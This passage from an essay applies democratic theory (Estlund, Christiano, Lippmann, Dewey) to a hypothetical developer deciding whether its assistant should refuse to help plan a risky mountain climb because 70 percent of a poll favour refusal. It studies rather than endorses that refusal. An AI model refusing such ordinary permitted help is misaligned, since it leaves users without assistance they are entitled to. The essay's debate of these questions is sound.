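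This counts against developers, because a user can reasonably doubt that a company knows best about a product it profits from. It also counts against the 70 percent, who want to overrule the climber. Caplan had pointed out that a majority bosses people as much as a panel of economists would, and Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006). Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much better reason than "because there are more of us."

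Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people, within limits, even when it is wrong. A jailer must not free a convict just because he thinks the jury made a mistake, and neighbors must not punish someone the jury acquitted. The verdict is binding partly because a trial tends to reach the right answer more often than chance would, and because people with very different outlooks can accept it as a way to decide. Estlund does not base democracy on numbers, or on fairness alone. If only fairness mattered, he says, a country could replace elections with a coin toss, since everyone would have equal influence if no one had any.

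This explains how people could have a duty to follow a decision they disagree with, which the argument for a binding instruction depends on but leaves unexplained. It also changes why competence matters, because competence alone doesn't give voters authority but helps give others a reason to obey the procedure. Surveying people who have seen no evidence is like asking a jury to vote before the trial. The developer might learn something from the result, but would have little reason to treat it as binding.

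Christiano gives a different reason to obey, which Brennan quotes and disputes in *Judgments of Superiority* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2016). Christiano argues that someone who disobeys a democratic law puts his own judgment above his fellow citizens', in effect "treating myself like a god or the others like children." The charge seems to fit a company that asks the public a question and then ignores the answer. But the majority would also be treating the climber like a child, so the argument works better for decisions people have to make together, such as how to fund mountain rescue.

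Estlund is concerned with governments, which force people to obey. By contrast, if a developer's assistant won't plan a climb, the user can still climb, and may be able to turn to another assistant or a guidebook. A company therefore needs less justification for its rules than a legislature does. It needs more than usual if users have nowhere else to go, or if its rules affect people who never chose the product, such as the volunteers who search for missing climbers.

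### The climb under each account

To find out what lies behind the 70 percent, the developer asks people for their reasons. It then picks 400 members of the sample at random and invites them to spend a weekend with climbers, rescuers and the accident records. In this group, too, 70 percent began by saying that the assistant should refuse. They learn that most people who can't get advice go anyway, and that they get into trouble more often than people with a good plan. By Sunday only 45 percent want the assistant to refuse:

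| Reason for refusing | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal would keep most climbers off the mountain | 30% | 5% |
| Rescuers should not have to risk their lives | 20% | 20% |
| Nobody should take such a risk | 20% | 20% |
| **Total** | **70%** | **45%** |

If the developer had only the 70 percent to go on, Lippmann would have it work out a rule with the people directly involved, such as climbers' clubs and rescue services, rather than follow the 70 percent. The rest of the country could insist that the developer give notice of a new rule and include a way to change it. If the rescuers wanted an independent inquiry into whether the assistant's advice causes accidents, and the developer refused, Lippmann would have the public side with the rescuers. If everyone accepted an inquiry, he would tell the public to keep an open mind and wait.

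Dewey would first ask whose business the climb is. He considers a doctor's appointment mainly private, but thinks medicine as a profession affects so many people that the public should examine and license doctors. One person's climb is likewise mostly his own affair, but an assistant that advises millions is more like a profession. The public could require it to check the avalanche forecast before suggesting a route, without deciding whether anyone should climb. He would have the developer treat the 70 percent as a reason to investigate, starting with the rescuers. He might answer differently if the climber were fourteen, since he thinks children need the public's protection more than adults do.

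The 20 percent who think nobody should take such a risk have the weakest claim to give orders, even if they are well informed. In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, Christiano bases both democracy and liberal rights on a single principle of public equality, and uses it to limit what a democracy may decide. On this reasoning, a majority can't appeal to equality to take away a person's equal right to run his own life. One assistant's refusal doesn't take away that right, though a law requiring every assistant to refuse would come closer to doing so.

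The fall to 45 percent matters more to Dewey than to Lippmann. The people who changed their minds had been wrong about what a refusal does, so Dewey would give their later answers more authority. But he would not switch sides just because 55 percent now want the assistant to help, since as many people as before worry about the danger to rescuers. The developer could respond by having the assistant advise climbers to carry an emergency beacon and tell someone their route. It could try this for a winter, ask the rescue teams whether their work had become more dangerous, and change the rule if it had.

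Lippmann would see the fall as evidence that the original majority was much less solid than it looked. He would not defer to the new majority of 55 percent any more than to the old one of 70 percent. Lafont would point out that the rest of the country has not spent a weekend with rescuers, and most of it probably still wants the assistant to refuse. The developer can publish the evidence that changed the participants' minds, but it can't claim that national opinion has changed.

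Now suppose the mountain is across the border, and nearly all the climbers and rescuers live there. Premises about what the respondents think and how well they reason no longer help much, because the developer has asked the wrong people. A better weekend of discussion would leave them better informed but would not give them standing. Ovadya and colleagues treat the population that a process represents as an input, so somebody has to choose it before the process starts. For Dewey, it should include the people across the border who are affected, though people at home whose relatives climb there would still have a claim.

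Lippmann reaches a similar conclusion by appealing to consent. "Distantly imposed rules usually lack the sanction of consent," he writes, and they take little account of local circumstances. He would have the developer deal directly with the foreign clubs and rescue services. People at home could still ask whether the developer had consulted those groups, since bystanders can judge that from anywhere. But if the rescuers abroad want the assistant to help because they would rather search for a climber who has a plan, neither Lippmann nor Dewey would let the 70 percent at home overrule them.
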